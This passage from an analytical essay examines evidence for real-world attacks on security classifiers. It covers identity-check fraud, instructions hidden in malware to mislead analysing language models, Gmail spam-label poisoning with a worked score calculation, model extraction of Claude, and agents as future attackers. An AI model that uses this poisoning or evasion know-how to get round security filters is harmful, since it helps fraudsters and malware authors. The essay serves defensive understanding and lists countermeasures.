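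Two more incidents would count if the target could be any AI system, not only a fraud or malware classifier. In 2016, 4chan users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abusive language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on answers from its model Claude. So extraction and poisoning do happen outside research, but the three companies wanted capable models of their own, whereas a malware author wants to know what a scanner will miss.

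Five of the 18 incidents involve someone trying to get past a security filter or an identity check, and MITRE's descriptions mention no copied model in any of them:

| Target | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition at a Shanghai tax office | Videos made from face photographs bought on the black market | Two people fraudulently collected $77 million |
| ID.me, an identity check for California unemployment benefits | A man wore the same wig in his selfie as in the photograph on a forged licence | At least $3.4 million paid out |
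| A commercial phishing detector | Altered logos | One component fooled, others flagged the sites |
| Identity checks at financial services | ProKYC, a tool for making fake documents and videos | On sale to criminals; no losses listed |
| Language models that analyse malware | Instructions hidden in a malware prototype | Failed on the models tested |

These cases support Apruzzese and colleagues, although three of the five concern identity checks rather than fraud or malware classifiers. The wig and the face videos worked because the attackers understood what the check compared, which they could learn by using it normally.

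The ATLAS catalogue is not a representative sample of attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and found several reasons to doubt the risk they posed. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a real system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. ATLAS also has no entry for the doctored files that caused false alarms at several antivirus companies, or for the attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter.

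### Scanning services for criminals

Malware authors can test their files in private without copying a classifier. Bursztein describes an "explosion" of underground services that help criminals make malware undetectable. Some test a file against all antivirus software. Others repackage malicious documents so that scanners miss them, and offer a warranty.

Police have acted against services that let criminals check whether antivirus products detect their malware. Scan4You let customers upload files anonymously and promised not to share them with antivirus companies. In 2018 a US court sentenced one of its operators to 14 years in prison. In May 2025, Dutch, US and Finnish authorities took down a similar service called AVCheck.

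These services show that criminals deliberately probe scanners and will pay to hide this from antivirus vendors. If they tested a file on VirusTotal instead, the vendors might get a sample before the attack begins.

The existence of services that scan files with many antivirus products doesn't show that anyone has copied a classifier. A customer who wants to know whether one file will get through needs only one set of verdicts, and can change the file and try again if any product flags it. An operator would be in a much better position to train surrogate models, because its records could contain many files and many products' verdicts on them. There is no public evidence that an operator has done this.

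The services are also poor evidence of poisoning. An operator that keeps its customers' files away from antivirus companies also keeps them out of the companies' training data. A poisoner would want the files in that data, and so would use a public site.

Criminals have less reason to copy antivirus products because private scanning services already let them test malware secretly against the real engines. A copy would still be faster for automated searches that need thousands of attempts, and it could imitate a cloud model that an offline engine doesn't include. Shutting down scanning services may make copies more attractive, but it also removes a convenient source of labels for training them.

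Bursztein also reports that rate limits on accounts and internet addresses have encouraged criminals to create fake accounts and hijack other people's computers, and that criminals now trade both on busy forums. Someone who wanted to spread extraction queries over 40 or 100 accounts could therefore probably buy the accounts.

### Spam reported as "not spam"

The best first-hand evidence of attempted poisoning comes from Gmail. Bursztein writes that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spam groups report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large attempts to skew its filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

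Spammers who control the receiving accounts can mark their own messages and so control the training labels, which Biggio and colleagues had doubted they could do. This makes the attack much simpler than a clean-label backdoor.

Gmail combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other techniques, so nobody outside Google can calculate the effect of a false report. The SpamBayes formula shows how false reports can change a filter's scores. Suppose a word appears in 500 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 good ones, which gives it a spam score of 0.91. If spammers add 1,000 messages containing the word and report them all as good, the score falls to 0.36 and the filter would treat the word as a sign of good mail.

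Google's account shows that criminals have tried to poison a security classifier on a large scale, but not whether they succeeded. Bursztein doesn't give the number of false reports, their share of the training data, or any measurement of the filter's performance before and after the attempts. Google evidently noticed these four attempts, but a smaller or slower one would have been harder to detect.

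Bursztein recommends three precautions, which presumably reflect Google's experience:

- Limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same user.
- Run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their answers before release.
- Keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must judge correctly.

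In the SpamBayes example, accepting only 50 of the 1,000 false reports would keep the word's score at 0.83, unless the spammers bought more accounts. The other two precautions are good at catching a general decline, but either could miss a backdoor if nobody has yet sent a message containing the trigger.

Attackers also abuse feedback to harm other people. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and Bursztein found a black-market post about using Google against a competitor. Neither example involves a fraud model, but they make it more plausible that a dishonest merchant would file false fraud reports if a payment company trained a model on those reports without checking them.

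### A poisoning claim without a traceable source

No comparable first-hand account of a poisoned production fraud detector seems to be public. Ganda claims in *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning* that Microsoft discovered in March 2024 that attackers had put 340,000 poisoned transaction records into a fraud detection system on its Azure ML platform over six months. According to the article, the system's accuracy fell from 94% to 67%, and $12 million in fraudulent transactions got through.

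Ganda, who runs a technology consultancy in Sydney, lists a 2024 Microsoft security blog post among the article's sources but gives no link, so readers can't trace the claim. Ganda also doesn't name an affected customer or explain how the records got into the training data.

The article's numbers are also suspiciously repetitive. It reports 340,000 poisoned records, 340 monitored measurements and average losses of $340 million. It also reports that 23% of production systems are poisoned every year, that 23 compromised models were found at financial institutions and that confidence scores rose 23%. This could be a coincidence, but without an account from Microsoft or an affected customer, the article is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a working fraud model.

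### AI agents

AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could change the economics that Apruzzese and colleagues describe. The contest teams succeeded through expensive human expertise. An agent that could suggest a change, test it and learn from the result might do some of that work more cheaply.

It is still only a prediction that criminals will use AI agents to probe or copy fraud and malware filters. Many of the newer cases in ATLAS involve agents and AI assistants, but mostly as targets. None describes a criminal using an agent this way.

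The closest documented case is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and attributed to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. LAMEHUG used a language model to write its commands as it ran. MITRE notes that commands generated this way may make malware harder to detect, but doesn't describe LAMEHUG testing them against a scanner.
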